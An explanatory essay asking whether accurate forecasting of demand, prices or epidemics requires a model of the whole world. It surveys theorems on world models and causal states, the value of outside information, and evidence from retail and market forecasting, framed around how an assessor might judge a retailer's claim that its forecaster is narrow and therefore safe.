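# Does accurate forecasting in one field require a model of the whole world?

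## The question: narrow forecasters and world models

Computers now make many numerical forecasts, such as next week's sales of a product, tomorrow's electricity load, the price of a share a minute from now, or hospital admissions for influenza over the coming month. Many of these systems do only one such job, which people who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have tended to find reassuring. Others think the reassurance cannot last, because prices, demand and epidemics depend on so much else that a system which predicts any of them really well must end up with a model of nearly everything.

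Suppose a retailer brings its demand forecaster to an outside assessor. The system predicts sales of each product in each region more accurately than anything the retailer has had before. The retailer argues that the system is safe because it models only demand. Real systems of this kind give the assessor some reason to hesitate before accepting that. Amazon forecasts demand for hundreds of millions of products a day. Its older systems worked from sales history, while its current model also uses weather patterns and holiday schedules. The company says the new forecasts contributed to a 20% improvement in regional forecasts for millions of popular items. A model that connects sunscreen with summer on Cape Cod already contains a little information about Cape Cod, so it is not obvious where a model of demand ends and a model of the wider world begins.

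The retailer's claim would matter for AI safety if it were true, because a system with no information about people, computer networks or its own operators has very little it could use to deceive or attack them, whatever its objective. Proposals for safe AI rely on narrowness for this reason. In a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler suggested controlling a problem solver's inputs and retaining only specialised knowledge, to limit what even a superintelligent system could do.

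### Three claims, and what would count against them

The strong claim is that accurate forecasting in a rich field is impossible without a model of most of the world. One good counterexample would refute it. This would be a forecaster built on data from a single field that was as accurate over several years as its best-informed competitors, and nobody could find much about anything else in its workings. But a defender can always reply that the narrow forecaster was not accurate enough, and then no observation counts against the claim. The assessor therefore has to set the standard of accuracy beforehand. The natural standard is the best result anyone gets on the same question by any means.

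The more modest, marginal claim is that narrow forecasters can be good, but each further gain in accuracy requires wider knowledge. Sellers of forecasting software make similar claims. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, advertises AI agents that look up weather, holidays and sporting events to capture the drivers of demand that "your historical data can't". The marginal claim would be less plausible if errors kept falling when developers only improved the method or added more data of the same kind, or if errors stayed the same when developers added outside information. Outside information is anything relevant to the quantity being predicted other than that quantity's own past values.

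The practical claim is that starting from a general model may be the way to get a good forecaster for the least money and labour, whether or not the task strictly requires a general model. A purpose-built model that performed as well for less money and labour would count against this claim. Current evidence leans in its favour, at least if "general" means trained on large and varied collections of time series. Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) report in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* that such models relieve users of designing a model for each dataset, and that further training on the dataset at hand consistently improves them.

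If the strong claim is right, either the retailer's sentence is false or its forecaster is mediocre. If only the marginal claim is right, the sentence may be true today but become false at the next upgrade, so the assessor should ask what went into the last one. If the practical claim is right, a narrow forecaster is possible but expensive, and the assessor has a reason to check whether the product sold as a demand forecaster contains something much more general.

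### The case for the strong claim

The boldest version of the claim comes from finance. In 2026 Ron Minsky, who co-leads the technology group at the trading firm Jane Street, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trading is "AGI complete", during a visit described in Jane Street's *A look inside our newest data center*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do roughly any intellectual work a person can. "Complete" is borrowed from computer science, where a solution to a complete problem can be used to solve every other problem in its class. Traders have to make predictions to work out what things are worth, and Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* quotes Minsky's reason for thinking this takes general intelligence: "All of the different problems of the world end up influencing what you're doing".

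Minsky and his colleague Eric Mannes recall an event that illustrates his point in a September 2026 conversation on the firm's own podcast, transcribed in Signals and Threads' *All Episodes*. On 20 April 2020, a crude oil future close to expiry settled below zero. A buyer who held that contract to expiry had to take delivery of a thousand barrels in Cushing, Oklahoma, where storage was filling up after the pandemic cut demand for oil. Trading systems built on the assumption that prices are positive broke. Nobody could have worked out from past oil prices how much storage was left.

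That is a good argument for something, but I doubt it reaches the strong claim.

 

The fact that mattered was the spare tank space in one town, and a forecaster that had it would have done better even with almost no other information about the world. The episode does show that nobody can list the relevant facts in advance. Jane Street's own practice is also hard to reconcile with the strong reading. According to Blockworks, the firm builds its own models because general ones from OpenAI and Anthropic are inadequate for turning years of financial data into a price prediction. Minsky's remark fits a whole trading firm, including its people, data buyers and many models, better than it fits any single forecaster inside one.

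An older, more philosophical argument appears in Yudkowsky's *Epistemic exclusion* (2015), which considers how to build an AI that does not model some chosen part of reality. One obvious difficulty, he wrote, is that "most facts are linked to a significant number of other facts". For example, a system might be designed to predict everything extremely well except what is in your basement. But the contents of the basement affect your shopping and your electricity bill, so a system built to predict those well would probably develop something that serves the same purpose as a model of the basement, even if it is not officially one. The same problem arises in arithmetic. A mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime must also avoid multiplying 3 by 111, because the product is 333.

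Suppose the retailer withholds all health data from its forecaster. Sales of cough syrup, tissues and tinned soup still rise together each winter, region by region, and the forecaster will predict these sales better if it has an internal quantity that rises and falls with influenza. Would it then have a model of an epidemic?

The answer depends on what a world model is. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, acknowledges that the term is still loosely defined and says that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. A workable definition is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes, which can be used to answer more than one question. The influenza quantity would qualify if someone could read it off and use it to predict which cities will have outbreaks next, but not if it were useful only for adding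 a few per cent to the January forecast for cough syrup. Only examining the trained system can show which is the case.

Yudkowsky's problem is also harder than the retailer's. He wants a system that lacks knowledge of one area but predicts everything else as well as possible, whereas a demand forecaster starts out knowing only one small area. He allows that an imperfect exclusion might be good enough for most practical purposes, and developers who try to keep chosen knowledge out of a model are counting on that.

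### Four meanings of "narrow"

The retailer's sentence would be vague even if the question about world models were settled, because people use "narrow" in four ways. A system may have narrow inputs (it receives little information), narrow knowledge (it stores little), narrow competence (it does few things well) or narrow authority (it has little power to act). It can be narrow in any one of these ways without being narrow in the others.

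A language model given one old company filing has narrow inputs, but its training text may reveal what happened next. Mannes, who helps lead Jane Street's work on outside data, describes the problem this creates for testing such a model on the past: "The LLM knows what happened to Enron". Enron was an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. The model may receive only a few pages from one of its filings, but the training text may include later filings and news of the bankruptcy.

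A forecaster with narrow knowledge can work across many fields. Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues (2026), in *TAFSUT*, trained the core of their forecaster only on artificial series, from a generator that mixes 24 kinds of process, including repeating cycles, bursts of arrivals and shifting volatility. The core forecasts real series from many fields, and on two public benchmarks it came first among models trained purely on artificial data. *Does Synthetic Data Help?* (2026) reports a similar result for Chronos-2, a forecasting model from Amazon. The version trained only on artificial series remains highly competitive with the version that also learned from real ones. These results are evidence against the strong claim, but weaker evidence than they appear, because a model can do well against others of its type without coming close to the best possible forecast in a rich field.

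In a chapter of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) discusses the reverse combination, broad knowledge with narrow competence. His example is a perfect machine translator, which would need to understand sport, chemistry, human motives and much else, but would only translate text. He concludes that a system's task can be limited without limiting the knowledge it draws on. He was writing about systems trained only to translate. General language models now translate and do many other tasks, so the narrowness in his example came from the training and the interface, and different training would have removed it.

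Some of Jane Street's strategies must respond to an incoming message in under 100 nanoseconds, which Blockworks compares to the time light takes to travel the length of a basketball court. That is too little time for a program to draw on much knowledge or for a person to object, so a very simple program can commit the firm's money on its own authority.

The retailer's sentence makes a claim about knowledge. The easiest evidence for the retailer to produce is a list of data feeds, but a list of inputs does not fully establish that claim. The retailer also wants the assessor to draw a conclusion about harm, which the claim about knowledge alone cannot support because harm depends heavily on authority.

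### How to tell whether a forecast is good

Judging a forecast's accuracy requires knowing its target, horizon and baseline. *How Decathlon runs demand forecasting at scale with Chronos-2* (Bruned, Giruzzi and colleagues) describes a system used by the sporting-goods retailer. Its target, the quantity to be predicted, is the number of units of each product sold per week. Its horizon, how far ahead the forecast reaches, is 12 weeks for the planners who order stock and 52 weeks for planning capacity. The baseline, the forecast that one would otherwise have used, comes from Decathlon's previous tool.

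Decathlon measures forecast error by dividing the sum of absolute errors by total sales. At 12 weeks, this figure fell from 39% to 28% in South East Asia and from 53% to 38% in Latin America. Latin America's error was still higher, but it fell by 15 points, compared with 11 in South East Asia. At 52 weeks the gains were smaller, at 6 points in South East Asia and 9 in Latin America. Decathlon still plans to add external data, including price and weather.

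For events that either happen or do not, forecasters commonly use the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. For someone who says 70%:

- the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- it does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, which makes a convenient baseline. Suppose the event occurs 70% of the time and no available information shows when. A forecaster who says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. This is the irreducible error, because nobody with the same information can expect to do better. It is only 0.04 below the baseline, so small differences in Brier score can matter a good deal.

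Irreducible error depends on the information available. Minsky says that competition among traders removes the patterns from prices until what is left looks like "our remaining uncertainty". But a firm that buys card-transaction data before a shop chain publishes its quarterly sales has a lower irreducible error than a firm that does not. Much of the dispute over the marginal claim is about how far buying such data lowers this error, and when buying more stops lowering it.

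### Three kinds of forecaster

The kind of model inside the retailer's product makes a large difference. It may be one fitted to a single field. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes the traditional routine, in which a researcher selects a model, estimates its parameters on the available series, and estimates them again as new data arrive. Decathlon worked this way from 2021 to 2024. It forecast the first 16 weeks with a neural network retrained every week, and the rest of the year with exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations the most weight. Such a model can hold little beyond the information in the company's own records and any covariates (outside variables such as price or temperature) that its builders supply.

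It may instead be a pretrained time-series model, a network trained on very many numerical series and then applied to new ones. Using such a model without further training is called zero-shot forecasting. Amazon's *Chronos-2* is an example. It was trained on a mixture of real and artificial series, and it accepts covariates. In Decathlon's tests it matched or beat the existing production model before it had any training on Decathlon's data, and the company now gives it extra training every six months. Setting up forecasts for a new region used to take about six months and now takes two or three. These results give the practical claim decent support, but the model is general only across numerical series, which contain no description of products such as ski gloves.

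The remaining possibility is a language-model forecaster, which is a general language model, usually with search and other tools, that takes a question in words and returns a probability. It can use the news that a rival shop has just closed, which no sales history contains. It also contains what it learned from its training text, most of which has nothing to do with shops. If the retailer built its system on one of these, the claim that the system contains information only about demand was false from the start, however few data feeds it has.

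## How much of the world a forecast needs in theory

The strong claim is about necessity, so a proof could establish it, and several theorems connect good performance with internal models. Finding models of most of the world inside today's best forecasters would not be enough, because somebody might later build a forecaster with a narrower model that did just as well.

### The good regulator theorem

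The oldest result comes from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator, such as a thermostat or an airport control tower, that responds to events in a system to keep the outcomes steady.

Conant and Ashby proved something weaker. They measured success by entropy, which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes become more scattered. An optimal regulator makes entropy as low as possible. If a regulator sometimes responded to the same state of the system in two ways that led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by choosing the response with the more common outcome slightly more often, so it would not be optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome.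 A designer can keep one of those responses and discard the rest without raising the entropy, which leaves a regulator with exactly one response to each state. Conant and Ashby count this table of responses as a model of the system.

The proof allows the table to have the same entry in every row. Suppose a water tank's level changes with the weather only while a valve is open. The best regulator keeps the valve shut in all weather. By the theorem's standard, this regulator is a model of the weather, though it contains no information about the weather. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good result either. A heating system that held every room at exactly 5°C all winter would score perfectly. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, and called those unnecessarily complex. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) says their paper may have "the most misleading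 title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematics paper.

A newer version of the good regulator theorem does hold for every good regulator, at least in deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) showed in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that if an agent keeps its system within the desired range, an observer can consistently interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment. But the observer supplies part of that interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. The result is of little use to an assessor, because a system doesn't have to store any minimum amount of information to be described as having beliefs.

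### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more definite result. It applies to an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in and chooses an action, and fixed probabilities then determine the next state. A goal is a state, or set of states, that the agent has to reach. A task can require the agent to complete a sequence of goals in order, and may offer several sequences as alternatives.

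Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. Goal depth, n, is the largest number of subgoals in any one sequence. The failure rate, δ, is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. On every task up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible chance. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.04, this agent must succeed at least 76.8% of the time.

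Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other given state. Theorem 1 shows that anyone who can query the agent can recover an estimate of P from its choices alone, for n greater than 1, with

error ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.04, the numerator is 0.5 and the denominator is 49 × 0.96 = 47.04, so the error is at most √0.0106, or about 0.10. If a transition's true probability is 0.5, an observer could therefore use the agent's behaviour to estimate it as between about 0.4 and 0.6.

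In a simple example of the extraction method, a robot must repeatedly try a door that sometimes sticks. The robot chooses between two tasks, "the door opens at most r times in 50 attempts" and "the door opens more than r times", and commits to one with its first action. When r is low, a competent robot picks the second task. As r rises, it switches to the first at about the median number of openings. If it switches at r = 15, the door opens about 30% of the time. A less competent robot may switch at slightly the wrong value of r, which is why the bound includes δ.

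Greater task depth can compensate for a much lower success rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) on tasks of depth 471 has the same error bound of 0.10. The bound is less informative for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, n = 50 and δ = 0.04 give a bound of about 0.02, which is twice the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still qualify. Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered models had low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

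"World model" here means a model of the environment in which the agent acts. The theorem implies a model of most of the world only if the agent's goals range over most of the world. A robot that can carry out any long sequence of tasks in a warehouse must encode how the warehouse responds to its actions, but the theorem doesn't imply that the robot must also model the street outside.

Theorem 2 concerns agents whose goal must be met in the very next state. Nobody can recover any information about the transition probabilities from the choices of an optimal agent of this kind, because it needs to identify only the action most likely to work. Likewise, a driver choosing the quicker of two roads doesn't need to know how long either takes.

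Theorem 1 assumed that the agent sees its state and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions, provided that δ is below one half. The resulting bound is looser, at about 0.18 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and depth 51. The result holds even for an agent that sees nothing, because the goals refer to the true states of the environment, and a blind agent can achieve such a goal without any sign that it has done so. It has to judge which of two tasks it is more likely to complete by moving at random, and that judgement reveals P. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, an optimal agent may need no knowledge of the transitions.

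None of these results apply to a pure forecaster, which takes in data and outputs a number or a distribution. It has no actions to choose or goals to reach, so depth and failure rate are not defined for it. Zhu distinguishes passive predictive models, which learn regularities over time from observations, from models that predict how an environment responds to actions. The retailer's demand forecaster is passive. It predicts sales while the retailer prices and advertises as usual, and its score does not depend on what would happen if the retailer doubled every price. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) draws the same distinction formally, between modelling the effects of actions nobody takes and predicting under the policy in force.

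A forecaster that predicted the result of every possible action in every possible state would contain a world model by definition, so a defender of the strong claim would not need a theorem to show it. Theorem 2 does not show that forecasters can do without probabilities. The myopic agent can because it only has to choose, but a forecaster has to report the probability, so an accurate one must encode the distribution of its own target. If the retailer connects the forecaster to a system that orders stock and pursues long sequences of goals, Theorem 1 may apply to the combined system, for the environment in which it acts.

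### Forecasts that survive change

The best theoretical support for the strong claim comes from an earlier result. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that a system which keeps making near-optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of the process that generates the data. This result does apply to forecasters, because it covers decisions that don't affect the environment. Richens and Everitt give classification and regression, the standard forms of prediction, as examples.

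A causal model records which variables influence which others, so it can predict what happens when somebody changes one of them. Ordinary data often cannot reveal these influences. As long as influenza drives sales of both tissues and cough syrup, a forecaster can predict either from the other. If the retailer then halves the price of tissues, tissue sales jump but cough-syrup sales do not. A forecaster that has learned only the correlation will greatly overestimate cough-syrup sales.

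The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The system must stay near-optimal under every "local" change to every relevant variable, whether or not it observes that variable, and under random mixtures of such changes. A local change ignores the other variables. Examples are fixing a variable at some value or adding a constant to it.
- The changes include taking away some of the system's own inputs.
- The system receives a description of each change but gets no chance to retrain.
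- At least some changes must alter the best decision.
- The relevant variables must include all common causes of one another, and each can take only finitely many values. The result also excludes a few finely tuned environments in which a variable has no effect on the expected score.

Under those conditions, the system's decisions are enough to work out the causal structure and the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly influences the score. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt checked this in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables each.

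The variables that influence a forecaster's score include the target, its causes and the causes of those causes. For example, influenza affects sales of cough syrup, and weather, travel, vaccination and school terms affect influenza. Traced back far enough, the causes of an ordinary sales figure include a good part of human life. There is a proof that a forecaster would have to encode all these variables to stay near-optimal whatever happened to any of them, which is very nearly the strong claim.

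But the proof is about a forecaster that stays accurate under any change, and nobody has one. The result also depends heavily on the condition about taking away inputs. If a forecaster always has all the direct causes of its target as inputs, and the way they produce the target stays the same, it can ignore more remote causes, because those act only through the direct ones. For the oil price in April 2020, spare storage at Cushing was a direct cause and the pandemic a more remote one. Ignoring remote causes works best over short horizons. For a forecast three months ahead, the direct causes have not happened yet, so the forecaster must predict them from their own causes.

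Richens and Everitt expect systems that are robust to fewer changes to contain less causal knowledge. An assessor can use this by asking the retailer which changes the forecaster must stay accurate under. If the answer is price changes, the forecaster needs a causal model of price. If the retailer promises accuracy whatever happens, the forecaster needs a very broad model, and the retailer cannot also say that it models only demand.

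Richens and Everitt left out forecasts that alter what they predict. For example, a forecast of low sales can lead to empty shelves, and so to low sales. But *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

### What optimal prediction does require

One can also start from the series itself and work out the smallest predictor that loses nothing. Computational mechanics, a branch of the study of complex systems, does this. Consider every possible past of the series. Put two pasts in the same group if they give the same probabilities for everything that could come next:

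past A ~ past B if P(future | A) = P(future | B)

These groups are called causal states. *Causal blankets* (2020) describes them as the coarsest grouping of pasts that keeps full predictive power, and *Computational Mechanics* proves that no equally accurate representation is smaller. A predictor built from them only needs to track which group the past belongs to.

Suppose a complex machine the size of a city outputs only one fair coin toss a second. For someone who sees only the tosses, every past gives the same forecast, 50% heads, however complex the machine is. There is therefore only one causal state, and the best possible predictor always outputs 50%.

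A slightly more complex case is a shop that never runs a promotion two weeks in a row and otherwise decides by tossing a coin. The forecast depends only on whether the shop ran a promotion last week, so there are two causal states however long the shop's records go back. No amount of detail about its rent, staff or suppliers would add a third state.

This is strong evidence against any general rule that a complicated world requires a complicated forecaster. But a simple process can also require a complicated forecaster. Suppose a sound machine part has a fixed chance each week of becoming worn, and a worn part has a fixed chance each week of breaking, at which point an engineer replaces it. The observer sees only the breakages. The part is more likely to be worn with each week that passes without one, so the best forecast depends on how many weeks have passed since the last breakage. Each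 possible count is a separate causal state, and the count has no upper limit. The best predictor therefore needs infinitely many states, even though the part has only two conditions, but a handful of states would come close enough for any practical purpose.

The word "causal" can also mislead. *Causal blankets* notes that when part of the system is hidden, these states reflect only predictive power and may not show what would happen if someone intervened. A forecaster with exactly the right causal states for cough-syrup sales could still get the forecast wrong when the retailer halves the price of tissues.

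Causal states describe an ideal, and a trained forecaster might be accurate while containing much more. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to establishing how much an accurate forecaster must contain. Nayebi reduces prediction to a series of two-way bets, which the system places without affecting the outcome. Suppose one side of a bet wins 70% of the time, and the system's success rate is on average within 2% of the best possible. It can then put a probability of at most 3.5% on the wrong side. If two pasts call for opposite bets, a system that accurate has to distinguish them in its memory. If no bet depends on the difference, the system doesn't have to distinguish them, and Nayebi says that no theorem of this kind could show that it must.

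Yamin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for agents. An agent must distinguish two environments in memory if the same situation requires incompatible actions in each. It can treat environments that work differently inside as the same if the same actions are close to best in both. A forecaster can likewise ignore much of the world. For example, a warm December and a mild influenza season may lower cough-syrup sales by the same amount for the same number of weeks. If so, the forecaster needs only one state for both, such as "less winter illness than usual", and doesn't need a model of an epidemic.

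How much of the world a forecast needs depends on the questions it has to answer. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, requires the designer of a world model to state its tolerance, its horizon and the set of questions it has to answer. If the retailer adds 52-week forecasts to the 12-week ones, or forecasts for each town as well as each region, the model may have to distinguish between histories that it could previously treat as the same state.

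### The price of outside information

Causal states depend on which parts of the past the forecaster can see. If an engineer opened the coin machine and found that its gears determined each toss in advance, a forecaster who could see the gears could predict every toss. Information theory measures how much seeing the gears reduces the forecaster's uncertainty about the next toss.

Start with entropy again, now measured in bits. For a target Y whose possible values have probabilities p, the entropy H(Y) is the sum of −p log₂ p over those values. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Write H(Y | X) for the average entropy that remains once the forecaster has X, the target's own past. The value of outside information Z is the conditional mutual information

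I(Y; Z | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z)

This is how much uncertainty Z removes beyond what the past already removes. For the coin machine, it is one bit per toss. It also equals the average amount by which knowing Z improves an ideal forecaster's logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It can be zero but never negative, because an ideal forecaster can always ignore Z.

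Economists have long used a related test devised by Clive Granger. A second series is irrelevant by his standard if removing its history, and nothing else, leaves the forecast unchanged. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* explains that the usual version compares only average forecasts, which can be equal even when the distributions differ. For example, an approaching election might leave the expected exchange rate unchanged but make large moves in both directions more likely. The election would be irrelevant by the usual test, but its conditional mutual information with the future exchange rate would still be positive.

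When the variables follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the formula becomes very simple. Let R² be the share of the target's variance that the forecast explains. Then

value of Z = ½ log₂ [ (1 − R² without Z) / (1 − R² with Z) ] bits per forecast

Suppose weather data raise the explained variance from 70% to 85%. The unexplained variance halves, from 30% to 15%, so the data add ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, of information per forecast, and the typical error shrinks by about 29%. Going from 85% to 92.5% halves the unexplained variance again and adds another half a bit, though the gain in percentage points is only half as large. Someone who looks only at the percentages will therefore underrate later improvements.

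How much of the world a forecast needs depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. If each value in a series is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random shock, so that neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, the series' own past explains a fraction 0.9^(2h) of the variance h steps ahead.

| Steps ahead | Explained by the series' own past | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 35% | 65% |
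| 10 | 12% | 88% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 98.5% |

The series' own past gives about 1.2 bits of information about its value one step ahead and about 0.09 bits about its value ten steps ahead. A forecaster that uses only this past could therefore look excellent at predicting tomorrow's sales but nearly useless at predicting next quarter's.

The large unexplained share at long horizons does not mean that broad knowledge will improve the forecast. That share comes from future shocks, and outside information helps only if something observable today helps predict them. For example, the calendar shows when a school holiday will fall, but usually nothing observable today helps predict a warehouse fire in eight weeks, so for that part of the error a model of the whole world would do no better than the sales history. The table gives the largest improvement that outside information could bring at each horizon.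 The actual improvement depends on the field.

### When another variable pays

The ideal forecaster described so far already knows every relationship. Real forecasters must estimate relationships from data, and extra information can then make their forecasts worse.

Suppose a forecaster fits a linear equation to n observations by least squares, the standard method, and is deciding whether to add one more covariate. If the covariate truly explains a share s of the variance left unexplained by the others, including it removes that share from the forecast error. But the forecaster has to estimate the covariate's coefficient, and errors in the estimate add back roughly 1/n of that variance. Adding the covariate therefore improves the forecast only if s is greater than about 1/n.

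The threshold is 1% with 100 observations and 0.0001% with 1,000,000. A small firm forecasting from two years of weekly figures is better off ignoring almost everything, while a company with a million usable observations can improve its forecasts by including influences too faint for anyone to notice. More influences become worth including as the data grows, which is a good argument for the marginal claim.

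Even under this rule, the added breadth may be worth little. Suppose, for illustration, that the most useful covariate explains a quarter of the remaining variance, the next a ninth of what then remains, the next a sixteenth, and so on. With 100 observations, about ten covariates are worth including, and together they leave 55% of the variance unexplained. With a million observations, about a thousand are worth including, and they leave 50%. Using a hundred times as many covariates improves each forecast by less than a tenth of a bit, which a trading firm might pay for but a grocer might not notice. If the influences declined more slowly, breadth would be worth much more, so how quickly they decline is a crux in the disagreement over whether narrow forecasters will stay competitive.

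Considering more variables is harder because the forecaster doesn't know in advance which ones matter. If an analyst tries a thousand useless variables on 100 observations, the best of them will appear to explain about a tenth of the remaining variance by luck. Prior knowledge of which variables are plausible is therefore valuable, and a general model could help by supplying it, even when the final equation is small.

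The other is that n can be much smaller than it looks. A retailer with a million products and two years of weekly sales has 104 million sales figures. It can learn a lot from them about how a product's own price affects its sales, because prices vary from product to product. But interest rates are the same for every product in a given week. If each week's other surprises also affect all the products together, the retailer has closer to 104 observations of the effect of interest rates than 104 million. For economy-wide influences, the threshold may therefore stay near 1% however many products the retailer sells.

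### Large models against small ones

Economists had an early chance to test whether broader models forecast better. By around 1970, several groups had built large macroeconometric models of the United States, with linked equations for consumption, investment, prices, interest rates and much else. These were the closest thing economics had to a world model. The smaller alternatives were autoregressions, which predict each series from its own past values, and ARIMA models (autoregressive integrated moving average), which also use the series' changes and past forecast errors.

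In 1972 Ronald Cooper compared seven quarterly models of the American economy with simple autoregressions, and the autoregressions were as accurate or more accurate for many of the variables. The same year Charles Nelson compared ARIMA models with the large model built by the Federal Reserve, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania. The large model fitted the estimation period more closely, but the ARIMA models had smaller errors on most variables in the quarters that followed. Nelson also calculated the best weighted average of the two forecasts within the estimation period, and it gave meaningful weight to the ARIMA forecasts. The large model had therefore left out useful information from each series' own past.

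Twenty years of quarterly data give 80 observations, so by the 1/n rule another covariate has to explain more than about 1.25% of the remaining variance to be worth including. In a vector autoregression, where past values of every variable help to predict each variable, the number of coefficients is the square of the number of variables times the number of past periods. With four past quarters, three variables need 36 coefficients and thirty variables need 3,600. Economists who built the large models kept the number of coefficients down by using economic theory to leave out most links, and the forecasts suffered where the theory was wrong or the economy changed.

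These comparisons count against the idea that a broader model automatically forecasts better. They are weaker evidence about how well broad models could forecast with more data and better methods, and Nelson tested forecasts one quarter ahead, where a series' own past is most useful for prediction. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* reviews methods statisticians have since found for handling many variables. The LASSO sets most coefficients to exactly zero, Bayesian methods pull them towards default values, and factor models compress a large panel of series into a few common movements. Each lets a forecaster include more of the economy than plain least squares could handle, provided that the economy has the simple structure the method assumes.

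## Financial markets

Finance has far more data than macroeconomics, and a trader can profit from a slightly better forecast the same day. Traders have therefore had a strong incentive to find out whether information from outside finance greatly improves forecasts. Their experience suggests that the value of this information depends mostly on how far ahead they are forecasting.

### The next few seconds

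An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the standing offers to buy and sell. Suppose buyers are bidding for 1,000 shares at $79.99, while sellers offer only 200 at $80.00 and more at $80.01. A few ordinary purchases will use up the 200 shares. The mid-price, halfway between the best buying and selling prices, will then rise by half a cent. If the larger quantity were on the selling side, the mid-price would be more likely to fall next.

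In *Universal features of price formation in financial markets*, Sirignano and Cont (2018) trained neural networks to predict the direction of the next mid-price move from the history of the order book. Their data covered every order, trade and cancellation for about 1,000 NASDAQ shares. They trained a separate network for each of several hundred shares, using only that share's data, and one "universal" network on the pooled data. In tests on data from June to August 2015, the universal network consistently beat the separate ones. It was also about ten percentage points more accurate than linear models fitted to single shares.

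They then left 25 shares out of the training data. A network trained on the other 464 was more accurate than the specialised network for each of the 25, by 1.45 points on average. It was only 0.15 points less accurate than a network trained on all 489.

This network is broad enough to work for companies that weren't in its training data, but it receives no news, accounts or economic statistics. Sorting the training data by industry didn't improve it. Training on 19 months of orders instead of one month raised accuracy by 7.2 points, and a longer stretch of recent order history also helped. These gains came from more data of the same kind, which counts against the marginal claim, at least for this target.

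So little information is enough because orders directly cause price moves. A rumour of war can affect the next price move only by leading somebody to place or cancel an order, and the network has most of those orders as inputs. A system that read the rumour before other traders acted on it might briefly do better. Sirignano and Cont showed that the order book supports a good forecast, but they didn't test whether adding news would improve it.

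The network remained about as accurate 18 months after its training ended, without any adjustment. Jane Street, by contrast, continually retrains its models because they decay, according to *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*, a summary of Minsky's conversation with Dwarkesh Patel. A likely explanation is that the link between the queues and the next price move is nearly mechanical, while the patterns a firm can profit from change as its rivals adapt.

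### How quickly the signal fades

In *How and When Are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?*, Aït-Sahalia, Fan and colleagues found large and pervasive predictability over very short horizons, and contrasted it with long horizons, where predictability is rare and inconsistent. They could predict price direction over the next five seconds with 63% accuracy, according to IR Impact's *Movement of lower-priced stocks easier to predict for HFT firms* (2022). *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets* (2022) tested ten shares at horizons from 10 to 1,000 order-book updates and found that predictability generally lasted longer for shares whose order book changed many times for each change in price.

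A day ahead, good models get the direction right about 51% of the time. The drop from 63% to 51% is much larger than it looks. If forecasts and returns follow a joint bell curve, then

share of directions correct = ½ + arcsin(√R²) / π

where R² is again the share of variance explained. An accuracy of 63% corresponds to an R² of about 16%, and 51% to about 0.1%. The five-second forecast therefore explains roughly 160 times as much of the variance. *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R² and Directional Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that a modest edge in direction goes with an R² so close to zero that an imperfect model can easily score below zero.

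### How the world gets into a price

Over months, the order book is nearly useless, and the price depends on what the company will pay its owners and how heavily investors discount future money. A textbook formula for a company whose payments grow steadily is

price = next year's payment / (discount rate − growth rate)

With a payment of $5, a discount rate of 7% and growth of 2%, the share is worth $100. If the central bank surprises investors and the discount rate rises to 7.5%, the share falls to about $91. A war that cuts expected growth to 1.5% has the same effect. Earnings reports change the estimates of payments and growth. If investors expect bad earnings, higher rates or a war, the price has already fallen, so a forecaster has to predict what will surprise other investors.

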